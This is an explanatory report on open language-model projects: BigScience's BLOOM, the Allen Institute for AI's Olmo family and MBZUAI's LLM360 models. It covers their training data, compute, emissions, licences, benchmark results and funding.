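BigScience released BLOOM in six sizes, from 560 million parameters up, with the code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. BLOOM falls short of fully open because only 223 of the 498 parts of its training corpus, ROOTS, are publicly available. Licences, privacy risks or agreements with the original custodians prevented BigScience from distributing the other 275. Researchers who want to study the whole corpus have to apply with a suitable project, so an outsider can't repeat the run exactly or search all the training text without permission.

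All of the text in the Pile and the Common Pile was published. BigScience could train on a newspaper's archive without releasing the articles publicly, but this made its training harder to reproduce.

The model's licence is a second restriction. The code has an ordinary open source licence, but BLOOM's weights come under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which forbids 13 kinds of use. These include breaking the law, harassing or impersonating people, spreading falsehoods to harm others, giving medical advice, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must impose the same rules on the next user. ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022), which reproduces the full text, classifies the licence as "Proprietary Free".

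BigScience wanted to publish the model while keeping some responsibility for what people did with it. Some of the rules are very broad, however. The medical clause makes no exception for a hospital that has tested the model carefully, and another clause requires users to disclose machine-generated text "in any context". A commenter in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a public discussion that BigScience opened, had "a serious concern" about the disclosure clause.

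Enforcement is a bigger weakness. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of a later version of the licence, imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone. The paper finds it unclear whether the victim or BigScience could sue. BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", an informal group with no budget for lawyers. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but nobody can do that to a copy on a stranger's computer. The rules are therefore more likely to influence a company with a legal department than a harasser.

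The model's size also limited access. The weights take up 329 gigabytes, so a group needed at least five A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. One online deployment that Le Scao and colleagues measured used 16 GPUs. Few university groups had that much hardware to themselves in 2022.

### Energy and emissions

Le Scao and colleagues report that training used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity. Dividing that by the GPU-hours gives 400 watts per processor, the A100's rated maximum, so the figure was almost certainly calculated from the chip's specification rather than measured.

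France generates most of its electricity from nuclear power, and its grid emitted only 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so the electricity used to train BLOOM produced 25 tonnes. Training OPT took a quarter less electricity but produced 70 tonnes, because its grid emitted more per kilowatt-hour. At the US average of 385 grams, which *LLaMA* (2023) uses to compare models, BLOOM's electricity would have produced about 167 tonnes.

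GENCI advertises the 25 tonnes, but Le Scao and colleagues also give a fuller estimate of 81 tonnes, which adds 11 for manufacturing the equipment and 45 for the electricity that the computing cluster draws when idle. Both figures cover only the final run, which caused about 37% of the emissions from all of BigScience's computing on Jean Zay. Test models and evaluation caused the rest. If emissions are proportional to computing, the whole project used 2.7 times as much computing as its final run, well below the 5.6 times that Ai2's figures imply for Olmo 3.

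Outsiders can easily misestimate a model's training emissions when its developer does not publish them. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) applies a general method to many models and estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM, mostly because of its assumptions about where the model was trained and how the electricity was generated.

### After the workshop

BigScience held its last event on 27 May 2022, while BLOOM was still training, and released the model in July. Some working groups carried on to finish their papers. Hugging Face hosts the models, the logs and the distributable parts of ROOTS, so the survival of this publicly funded work now depends largely on a private company.

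BigScience's most direct successor was BigCode, which Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow to build code-writing models such as StarCoder. BigCode kept BigScience's open way of working and approach to licensing, as its *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* shows. BigScience's lawyers and researchers had already adapted the BLOOM licence, with few changes, for other developers' models, according to Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. BigCode did not try to train another general model on BLOOM's scale.

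Part of the reason is that BigScience existed to produce one model with one grant. Afterward, no organization was left to apply for another grant, and Hugging Face's staff had other work. The participants may have been willing to continue, since almost 70% of those who answered a closing survey said they would join a follow-up, though only 24 people replied.

BLOOM's design also became outdated quickly. During training, DeepMind researchers published evidence that developers were making models too large for their training text, and that about 20 tokens per parameter was a better ratio. BLOOM was on course for about two. The team responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text to the 341 billion in ROOTS, but could not change the model's size. By the new rule, the same computing power would have been better used to train a model of about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens,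 three times what ROOTS contained. Seven months after BLOOM's release, Meta introduced its LLaMA models, some small enough to run on a single GPU, and researchers had less reason to want a 176-billion-parameter model that needed at least five.

A shortage of public computing is a less likely explanation. CNRS, the national research agency to which IDRIS belongs, reports that GENCI later received €40 million for an extension that added 1,456 H100s to Jean Zay. At the speed Ai2 achieved on that chip, the new processors could repeat the BLOOM run in about ten days. A Swiss programme has since trained a large multilingual model on its own public supercomputer.

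## The Allen Institute for AI and the Olmo models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has been improving its Olmo family of open models since 2024. It is a permanent institute with a rich backer, unlike BigScience, which broke up once it had trained its model. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started Ai2 in Seattle in 2014. His company Vulcan paid for it at first, and his estate later took over the funding. About 200 people worked there in March 2026, according to GeekWire.

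The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops the Olmo language models. For Olmo 3, Ai2 published the text used in each training stage and reported the processors and days each stage took, so outsiders can follow the recipe from raw web pages to a finished reasoning model.

### From Dolma to Olmo 3

Ai2 released the first Olmo in early 2024, along with Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens. According to the paper *Dolma* (2024), Ai2 ran the experiments for the corpus on LUMI, a European public supercomputer, through a partnership with the chipmaker AMD and the Finnish computing centre CSC.

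Olmo 2 came in versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints among the releases. It also describes training on a separate mix of higher-quality text at the end, a step that became the midtraining stage of later models.

A parallel project, Tülu 3, dealt with post-training. Nathan Lambert, who organized much of it, recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the aim was to make a better assistant from Meta's base model than Meta had. The team planned to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025, but got a chance to train a bigger model and finished in November. The researchers worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter version.

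### Filtering and mixing Dolma 3

Ai2 trained Olmo 3's base models on Dolma 3, a dataset drawn mostly from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl. It started with 252.6 billion pages and dropped spam, adult sites, pages in languages other than English, and pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies reduced the total to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion, about 4% of the original pages. Finally, Ai2 removed passages that recurred across pages, such as menus and footers.

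The second-largest source is a new collection of PDFs. Ai2's own crawler gathered 238 million of them, mostly from academic sites, without bypassing paywalls or ignoring site owners' instructions to crawlers. Software called olmOCR converted them to plain text. Personal information such as a name and an employer belongs on a conference paper but not on a published bank statement, so Ai2 used a language model to classify each PDF by document type and removed personal documents of types that people do not normally publish. After further filtering, 108 million PDFs remained.

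Ai2 did not use all the text it had kept. It used some sources several times and only part of others:

| Source | Available tokens (billions) | Tokens in the training mix (billions) | Share of mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 | 409 | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 | 152 | 2.6% | 4.5 |
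| arXiv papers | 21 | 51 | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4 | 3 | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Ai2 chose these proportions using small experiments. It trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on 3 billion tokens with a different random mix. For every test task, it fitted an equation to predict a model's score from its mix. It then searched for the mix with the best predicted average score, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

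The rule of thumb was to train five small models for each source or topic, so choosing among 24 web topics takes 120 models. Together, these models need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train the 32-billion-parameter model, by the usual formula for training compute.

Models this small guess at random on most multiple-choice tests, so their accuracy reveals little. Ai2 instead measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, expressed in bits per byte:

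bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

Ai2 tested a new web mix, with much more text about science and software, on models with a billion parameters. The average score across 54 tasks fell by 0.056 compared with the natural proportions, which is an improvement because lower scores are better. Thirteen of the tasks got slightly worse. The score can improve long before a model starts choosing the right answer.

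The data sources kept changing while Ai2 was choosing the proportions of its training mix, and the PDFs arrived late. To avoid starting over with each change, Ai2 kept the proportions it had already chosen, treated that mix as a single source, and tested only how much of the new material to add.

Ai2 used these experiments to decide how much text to take from each topic, then used a quality score to choose the pages. It had removed duplicates so thoroughly partly because it wanted to control how often each page was repeated. In one example, it drops the worst 40% of pages and includes the best 5% seven times.

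Ai2 published the larger Dolma 3 pool as well as the training mix, so another group can test a different selection without repeating the filtering. It also released a sample of about 150 billion tokens for experiments that need less compute. Unlike EleutherAI's Common Pile, Dolma 3 is mostly ordinary web text. This gave Ai2 far more text but exposes it to the kind of copyright complaint that led to the takedown of the Pile.

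### Pretraining

Ai2 pretrained the 7-billion-parameter model on 5.93 trillion tokens and stopped the 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion. By the usual formula, the larger run took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.7 times as much as BLOOM, though the model has less than a fifth of BLOOM's parameters.

The run used about 977,000 GPU-hours, starting with 9.5 days on 512 H100 GPUs and continuing for 35 days on 1,024. At Ai2's stated speed of 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU, 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours. The difference is roughly a fifth of the total, and most of it was lost to crashes, restarts and other engineering problems.

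A model is hard to judge partway through pretraining because a high learning rate makes it perform worse than it would if the rate were gradually lowered. At regular intervals, Ai2 took a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained it with a falling learning rate, and tested it. This took too much compute for the larger model, so the team averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart, which gives a similar estimate with almost no extra compute.

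Olmo 3's architecture is close to Olmo 2's. The main change is that three of every four layers limit attention to a window of 4,096 tokens, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts. Comparing the two generations therefore mostly means comparing their data. After pretraining, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 48 on Ai2's mathematics tests and 30 on its coding tests, compared with 33 and 16 for Olmo 2, even though Olmo 2 had trained on a trillion more tokens. Olmo 3 did slightly worse on some tests of general knowledge, which Ai2 attributes to the emphasis on science and code.

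### Midtraining

The midtraining stage used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the number used in pretraining, but raised the larger model's mathematics score from 48 to 70 and its coding score from 30 to 40.

Ai2 ran dozens of short trials to find good text for this stage. A typical trial mixed 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a partly finished model on the mix, and compared the result with the same model trained on 10 billion tokens of only web text. For mathematics alone, the team tested 25 sources in 80 trials. It combined the most promising datasets in five rounds of full-length tests.

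Improving scores in one area often lowered them in another. When Ai2 left out question-and-answer data in favour of mathematics, code and reasoning, the model scored 61 in mathematics, compared with 57 for the final mix, but 70 on non-science multiple-choice questions, compared with 77. With no mathematics, code or reasoning data, the mathematics score dropped to 28 and the question-answering scores hardly improved.

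More than half of the final mix is text that Ai2 labels synthetic. Some of it is exam-style questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generated from Reddit discussions, and some is worked reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In other cases, Ai2 copied the method behind an existing dataset to avoid its licence restrictions. For example, SwallowMath, a dataset of rewritten mathematics pages, improved results but carried restrictions because its creators had used Meta's Llama. Ai2 ran the same instructions through Alibaba's Qwen3 and got a dataset that worked slightly better.

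Synthetic text makes the recipe harder to trace. Anyone can read and reuse the published text, but OpenAI and Alibaba have not released the training data for the models that generated it. A researcher may be able to trace an odd behavior in Olmo 3 to a synthetic document, but no further. The Common Pile avoids this problem by excluding text generated by language models.

Ai2 also searched the midtraining data for benchmark questions and found entire test sets in existing public datasets. Removing them lowered some scores but left others unchanged. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test whose questions had all leaked, the model did better when trained without them, perhaps because their format in the data differed from the test's.

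When the midtraining data included the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the trial model began writing those markers itself. Its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer find its answers. Ai2 left the markers out of midtraining and saved them for post-training.

For the larger model, Ai2 ran midtraining twice with different random seeds, using 512 GPUs for each run, and averaged the two sets of weights. The merged model scored 1.6 to 2.9 points higher in mathematics than the model from either run. The whole stage, including tests, took about a day and a half.

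### Training on long documents

Up to this point, the models had worked with at most 8,192 tokens at a time. Another stage raised this limit to 65,536, roughly the length of a short book. Ai2 trained the smaller model on 50 billion tokens in this stage and the larger one on 100 billion, which took about a day on 1,024 GPUs.

The academic PDFs were useful here because 22.3 million of them are longer than 8,000 tokens. Ai2 discarded the 20% that a standard compression program shrank most and the 20% it shrank least. This simple filter worked better than a more elaborate one. Few long documents contain exercises that require reading the whole text, so Ai2 had Olmo 2 write some, such as questions about how often a certain word appears, and inserted them into the documents.

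Only 34% of the text in this stage came from long documents. The rest was repeated midtraining data, included to preserve the model's performance on shorter texts. In early trials, this mix lowered scores on ordinary tests by 0.8 points, while a mix with 66% long text lowered them by 2.5. The final 32-billion-parameter model's mathematics score still fell from 70 to 61. The checkpoint from before this stage, which Ai2 also released, might therefore be a better base model for mathematics when long documents aren't needed.

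### Three kinds of post-training

Ai2 made three variants from the same base models. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Ai2 made Olmo 3 RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without the usual training steps in between. In reinforcement learning, software adjusts a model according to how well it performs a task.

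Ai2 trains Think in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates about 2.25 million worked examples. Most of the reasoning in them came from DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Ai2 filtered out incomplete reasoning, mentions of other developers, and passages reflecting Chinese political values.

Olmo 3 eventually stopped improving through imitation, and further training on answers from the stronger Qwen3 32B made it worse. In the second step, direct preference optimization, Ai2 paired each of those answers with a much worse answer to the same question from a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and trained Olmo 3 to favour the better one. Training on this contrast improved the model.

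The third step is reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. A program checks each mathematical answer against a reference and runs each piece of code on test cases. Another language model grades the chat answers. The software has Olmo 3 attempt each prompt several times and gives each attempt a score called the advantage:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the same prompt

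If two of eight attempts at a prompt are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average score is 0.25. The correct attempts get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the correct attempts. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Ai2's software discards such prompts and replaces them to keep the batch full.

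Most of the computing in this step goes into generating the attempts. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 used 160 GPUs to generate text and 64 to train the model on it, and the 64 were idle three-quarters of the time. Attempts averaged 14,628 tokens but could be more than twice as long. Waiting for the longest attempt in each batch would have wasted up to 54% of the generating time, so the software starts a new attempt as soon as another finishes.

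Ai2 made RL-Zero for testing reinforcement-learning methods. Researchers often run these tests on Qwen models, whose pretraining data is secret. In some of those experiments, meaningless rewards improved scores as much as correct ones, which might happen if a model had already seen the test questions. Ai2 removed any overlap between RL-Zero's reinforcement-learning prompts and the earlier training data, so researchers can be more confident that an improvement comes from the method they are testing.

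### What the run cost and how good the models are

These are the stages behind the 32-billion-parameter Think model, as Ai2 reports them:

| Stage | Material | H100 GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 512, then 1,024 | 9.5 days, then 35 days |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs | 512 per run | 1.5 days |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens | 1,024 | 1 day |
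| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | 256 for each of four runs | 2 days |
| Preference optimization | Up to 200,000 pairs | 64 per run | 18 hours, plus delays |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | 224 | 5 days |

The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Ai2 puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and counting the full cluster even when some of it was idle. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74, the cost would be $3.8 million. Neither figure includes the 7-billion-parameter models, salaries, or the experiments that made up most of Olmo 3's computing.

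In December 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 Think, made by continuing the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. At $2 an hour, that added about $226,000. Ai2's own tests compare both versions with Qwen3 32B:

| Test | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
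| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| Safety tests | 68.8 | 83.6 | 69.0 |

The Olmo model matches Qwen3 in mathematics, which is impressive because Qwen3 trained on about six times as many tokens. Its large lead on IFBench is less impressive, since Ai2 took some of its reinforcement-learning tasks from that benchmark's training set. The jump in its safety score is curious because the reinforcement-learning prompts have no separate safety category. Scores were still rising when Ai2 ran out of computing time.

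Ai2 describes the Olmo 3 family as the strongest fully open set of base models. This is true at 32 billion parameters, but an updated checkpoint of LLM360's 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 scores 73 in mathematics, compared with 61 for Olmo 3, and nearly matches it in code. All these models are far behind the best closed ones. Lambert considers Olmo "far from the frontier in performance" even within its size class, and according to Interconnects, fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been. Olmo's main use is studying how training works.

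### New models and tools in 2026

Ai2 has not yet released a successor on the scale of Olmo 3. Its releases in 2026 were smaller models and tools that test parts of a new design.

Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model released in March, combines attention with recurrent layers. Attention, which most language models use, can look up a particular detail from many pages back. Recurrent layers keep a compact summary of earlier text and update it with every token. Ai2 reports that Olmo Hybrid reached the same MMLU score as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with 49% fewer training tokens. If it processed tokens at the same speed, that would roughly halve the cost of pretraining. But the result comes from one benchmark, and Ai2 claims roughly double the efficiency only "in some cases".

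Olmo-core 3, released in October, is a new version of Ai2's training code, redesigned for large mixture-of-experts models. Around the same time, Google announced that it had repeated the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 pretraining run with its own software on its own TPU chips. A successful run on different hardware is good evidence that the published recipe doesn't omit details known only to its developers. However, few university groups can match Google's engineers and processors.

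Olmicro, released on 30 November, is for researchers with limited computing power. It consists of five hybrid models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with the same architecture and training recipe. Ai2 presents it as an update to EleutherAI's Pythia, because language models have changed substantially since Pythia's release in 2023. The Olmicro release includes checkpoints from throughout training, code, logs, test results and some shorter experiments with the architecture.

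Pythia still covers a wider range of sizes, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Results from Olmicro also may not apply to attention-only models such as Olmo 3.

Other Ai2 releases build on finished models. Ai2 published a method in *Nature* for converting an existing model to work on individual bytes instead of tokens, which helps with spelling and other details that tokens obscure. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from 1 December, describes an open research agent with 4 billion parameters, trained in simulated environments to search.

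### The NSF OMAI award

In August 2025, Ai2 won $152 million to build open models for scientific research over five years. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is providing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The project is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). "Multimodal" means that the models handle images and video as well as text.

Noah Smith, a senior research director at Ai2, leads the project. According to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the other investigators come from the universities of Washington, Hawai'i, New Hampshire and New Mexico.

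OMAI's computing cluster went into service in May 2026. It uses Nvidia's B300 systems, and Ai2 runs it with the cloud company Cirrascale. It handles large training runs and everyday experiments. Ai2's staff are asking scientists in other fields what they need from future models.

The award averages about $30 million a year. All of Olmo 3's GPU-hours would cost about $23 million at October 2026 rental prices, so OMAI could support model development on that scale, though it also has to pay for multimodal and scientific work. Nvidia benefits because the project creates more software and research that rely on its chips. The NSF expects scientists to be able to inspect and reproduce the results.

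### Departures and a change in funding

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 told its staff that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving after two and a half years. The chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, left too. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, which a nonprofit struggles to afford. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive, as he had after the first chief executive left in 2022.

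Later that month, GeekWire reported that Farhadi and Lebrecht were joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's multimodal models. Hajishirzi was also an investigator on OMAI and kept a professorship at the University of Washington.

The same article described a change at Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions. People familiar with the situation said the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with money for individual proposals. They expected future grants to favour practical uses of AI over building open models, and thought this partly explained why researchers who build models were leaving. All of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were already fully funded.

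The fund did not confirm this account. Its spokesperson said Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its wider strategy. Clark said Ai2 remained committed to its mission and to OMAI, and had an experienced team to carry on the work.

By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten people who had moved from Ai2 to Microsoft. The six newly named were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures" and pointed to the new cluster as a sign of progress. Ten is a small share of 200 staff, but all six were among the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3.

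Lambert was another of the 30. In a farewell post on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that changes were clearly coming after Olmo 3's release and described never getting another big post-training project started. Lambert wanted a fresh start but was not bitter about Ai2, and expected its research culture to survive "the rebuild". Lambert put more blame on a system in which scientists struggle to find support for ambitious public work while companies offer them far more money.

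Lambert's departure brought Olmo's losses to at least seven of its 30 core contributors, as well as Hajishirzi. Their successors have the data, code and logs, which is more than most teams inherit, but some of the work depended on experience. In post-training, for example, the researchers chose between checkpoints partly by informally judging each one's answers to a set of questions, which they called "vibe-tests".

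Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, had returned to Ai2 by May as research lead. In Ai2's announcement of the new cluster, Beltagy said the team planned to work on new architectures, models that handle several types of data from the start, larger-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Who leads Ai2 and whether another Olmo is coming

Clark still appears to be in charge. Ai2's *Newsletter archive* introduced him as interim chief executive in May, while the board looked for a permanent one, and no headline there or in Ai2's news list through November announces a successor.

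Many of those headlines concern applied work on cancer, robots, satellite images and climate, and some of that work has attracted new money. In November, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The grant fits the reported preference for practical projects, although Ai2 was doing such work long before the funding changed.

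Ai2 still trains its own models from scratch, however. On 9 October, it wrote that the next Olmo was "now in pre-training". It is a mixture-of-experts model that combines attention with recurrent layers, as Olmo Hybrid does.

The announcement doesn't give the new model's size, so it may or may not be larger than Olmo 3. It could have many more than 32 billion parameters in total and still take less compute per token to train, because only the active parameters count towards that compute. Ai2 decided to rebuild its training code for large models of this type, which suggests that it is planning something bigger.

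## LLM360 and its university backer in Abu Dhabi

LLM360's sponsor is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). MBZUAI is richer than the sponsors of the other projects described so far, and it has its own reasons for wanting models built. With its support, LLM360 went in two years from 7-billion-parameter models to one that took almost five times as much computation to pretrain as the largest Olmo 3 model.

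### From a joint project to a university institute

The project began in 2023 as a collaboration between MBZUAI, the American AI company Petuum and Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips. Researchers from several American universities also took part. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) complained that developers were disclosing less as their models improved. Meta had described LLaMA's training data without releasing it, and the developers of Mistral 7B had disclosed almost nothing about its training. *Crystal* (2024), a later paper on one of LLM360's first models, adds that training costs so much that many of the lessons are kept private.

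The university has since taken over the work. In May 2025 MBZUAI (2025) launched its Institute of Foundation Models, with laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Sunnyvale, California. The institute is the only organization named on the title pages of the two latest model papers, *K2-V2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). LLM360 remains the name of the model family and of its standard for releases. Eric Xing, who is listed last on the 2023 paper, was still the university's president in April 2026 and is one of two contacts for the November 2026 paper.

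MBZUAI and Cerebras provided the computers for the first models. Amber was trained on an in-house cluster and CrystalCoder on Condor Galaxy 1, a Cerebras cloud supercomputer. The next model was trained on Nvidia's cloud, and the latest ones on servers with Nvidia H200 chips. The papers' hardware sections describe these chips and the network in detail but omit the servers' location.

The UAE has other reasons for paying. The institute's launch announcement, carried by Intelligent Tech Channels, describes it as part of a long-term plan to diversify the economy and build "knowledge-based sectors". A press release from MBZUAI (2026), Cerebras and the Emirati technology company G42 presents a new model as a milestone for the country's "technological sovereignty". Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI opens Silicon Valley AI lab* also mentions technology transfer and soft power. A country can pursue all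 these aims without publishing its training data, though a model that researchers everywhere can study probably improves its reputation more.

### Amber and its 360 checkpoints

The LLM360 standard calls for a fully open release that includes every checkpoint the developer saved. EleutherAI's Pythia was the closest predecessor, but Liu and colleagues wanted a standard that developers would keep applying to up-to-date models. The "360" refers both to opening a model from all angles and to the 360 points in training at which the project releases data, a checkpoint and test results together.

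Amber, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was the first example. Its developers combined existing public datasets into 1.26 trillion tokens, shuffled them and divided them into 360 chunks of about 3.5 billion tokens. They trained on the chunks in order and saved a checkpoint after each. Checkpoint 100 was therefore trained only on chunks 1 to 100.

Researchers can use the chunks a checkpoint has not yet been trained on as a control group. If checkpoint 100 can complete a passage from chunk 40, it may have memorized the passage, or the passage may be easy to predict. A researcher can then test it on chunk 200, which it has not been trained on. Because the developers shuffled the text, the two chunks contain similar material, so a large difference in scores is good evidence of memorization.

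Liu and colleagues took 1,000 passages from each chunk, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and compared its next 32 tokens with the original:

memorization score = matching tokens ÷ 32

A model scores 0.75 if it gets 24 tokens right and 1 if it reproduces the passage exactly. Amber reproduced more than 1% of the passages exactly, and the share grew during training. Each checkpoint scored highest on the text it had been trained on most recently. The score for a given chunk dipped slightly as training continued, then rose again. The rise may partly reflect a general improvement at predicting text, which researchers can check against chunks the model has not yet been trained on.

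As with Pythia, researchers can also restart training from a checkpoint with different text. Liu and colleagues suggest increasing the share of Wikipedia halfway through to test a data mix, or turning a half-trained checkpoint into a medical or legal model.

Amber does not fully meet the standard because its developers did not save the optimizer states, the running averages of past updates that the training software uses to calculate the next one. A researcher can train Amber further from any checkpoint but cannot continue exactly as an uninterrupted run would have. The match between chunks and checkpoints is also slightly imperfect because the developers skipped four chunks that repeatedly caused numerical errors and repeated the first four chunks at the end.

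Liu and colleagues copied LLaMA's architecture and followed its settings closely, yet Amber averaged 45.2 on four benchmarks, against 49.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They point to the training data, which Meta had not described exactly. CrystalCoder, released at the same time with 143 checkpoints, used a more carefully planned mix of English and code and scored slightly higher than LLaMA on the same four benchmarks.

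### K2-65B and its loss spikes

The project then moved to much larger models called K2, which are unrelated to Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The computation figures below come from the usual formula and cover only the main pretraining stage.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Processors | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 224 A100s | 5.1 × 10²² |
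| K2-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 480 A100s | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion | About 3,200 H200s | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 375 billion (23 billion active) | 15.1 trillion | H200s, number not stated | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

*LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that K2-65B did better than LLaMA 65B and about as well as Llama 2 70B, while using roughly 35% less computation than Llama 2 70B. The model was stronger than Llama 2 in mathematics, code and medicine.

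The developers saved 380 checkpoints but had uploaded only 140 when the paper appeared, because each takes up more than 100 gigabytes. For the main stage they published every third checkpoint, so the public ones are about 12 billion tokens apart. They released all the training data in the exact order used for training.

That release carries the same legal risk as the Pile. The dataset's licence covers the collection but not the texts in it, and the paper's sample of book text begins with a copyright notice from the publisher Simon & Schuster.

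The K2-65B run also produced an unusual record of training problems. The loss sometimes jumped suddenly, and Liu and colleagues distinguish harmless spikes from "malignant" ones. The gradient, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the loss, usually becomes very large during a spike. The software caps the gradient's size, so a brief spike changes the model little. But some spikes lasted more than 100 steps, with small gradients at some of those steps, and these long spikes worsened the model's test results.

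Training had two major malignant loss spikes. Each time, the developers let the damaged run continue for a while and saved checkpoints from it before resuming from an earlier one. They published the checkpoints from the damaged runs separately. Most developers would have deleted them, and other researchers would need a great deal of computing to produce such failures in a model of this size.

### TxT360 and K2-V2

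LLM360 trained K2-65B on other groups' datasets because it was still building its own, TxT360. That dataset combines 99 snapshots of Common Crawl with 14 other sources, such as research papers, court opinions and patents. Its web portion contains about 6.4 billion documents.

LLM360 kept one copy of each document in TxT360 and recorded how many duplicates it had removed. A page may recur because many people thought it worth reposting, or because it is a standard privacy policy. Developers can decide for themselves how to use the count. For K2-V2, the institute gave web documents with two to five copies a weight of 3, and those with more than 1,000 copies a weight of 10. Ai2 instead used a quality score to choose which pages to repeat.

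K2-V2 is a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Its batches contained 1,200 sequences, and each copy of the model processed three sequences on eight GPUs, which implies 400 copies and 3,200 GPUs. At the speed Ai2 achieved on H100s, pretraining would have taken 4.8 million GPU-hours, or about two months on that many GPUs. Those GPU-hours would cost $13 million at the October 2026 price for H100s, which are less powerful than H200s.

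Another 2.7 trillion tokens of midtraining followed, in four stages that extended the amount of text the model could handle at once to about 524,000 tokens. The institute published this data too, under the name TxT360-Midas. It includes solutions to more than 250 million mathematics problems, and examples of over 100 kinds of reasoning, such as planning and working backwards from clues. The effect on the base model was dramatic:

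| Test | K2-V2 after pretraining | K2-V2 after midtraining | Qwen2.5 72B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.3 | 75.2 | 86.1 | 75.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 55.1 | 34.9 | 30.3 |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 27.8 | 91.4 | 58.5 | 43.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 0.0 | 46.9 | 1.7 | 14.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 57.6 | 61.8 | 75.4 | 60.2 |

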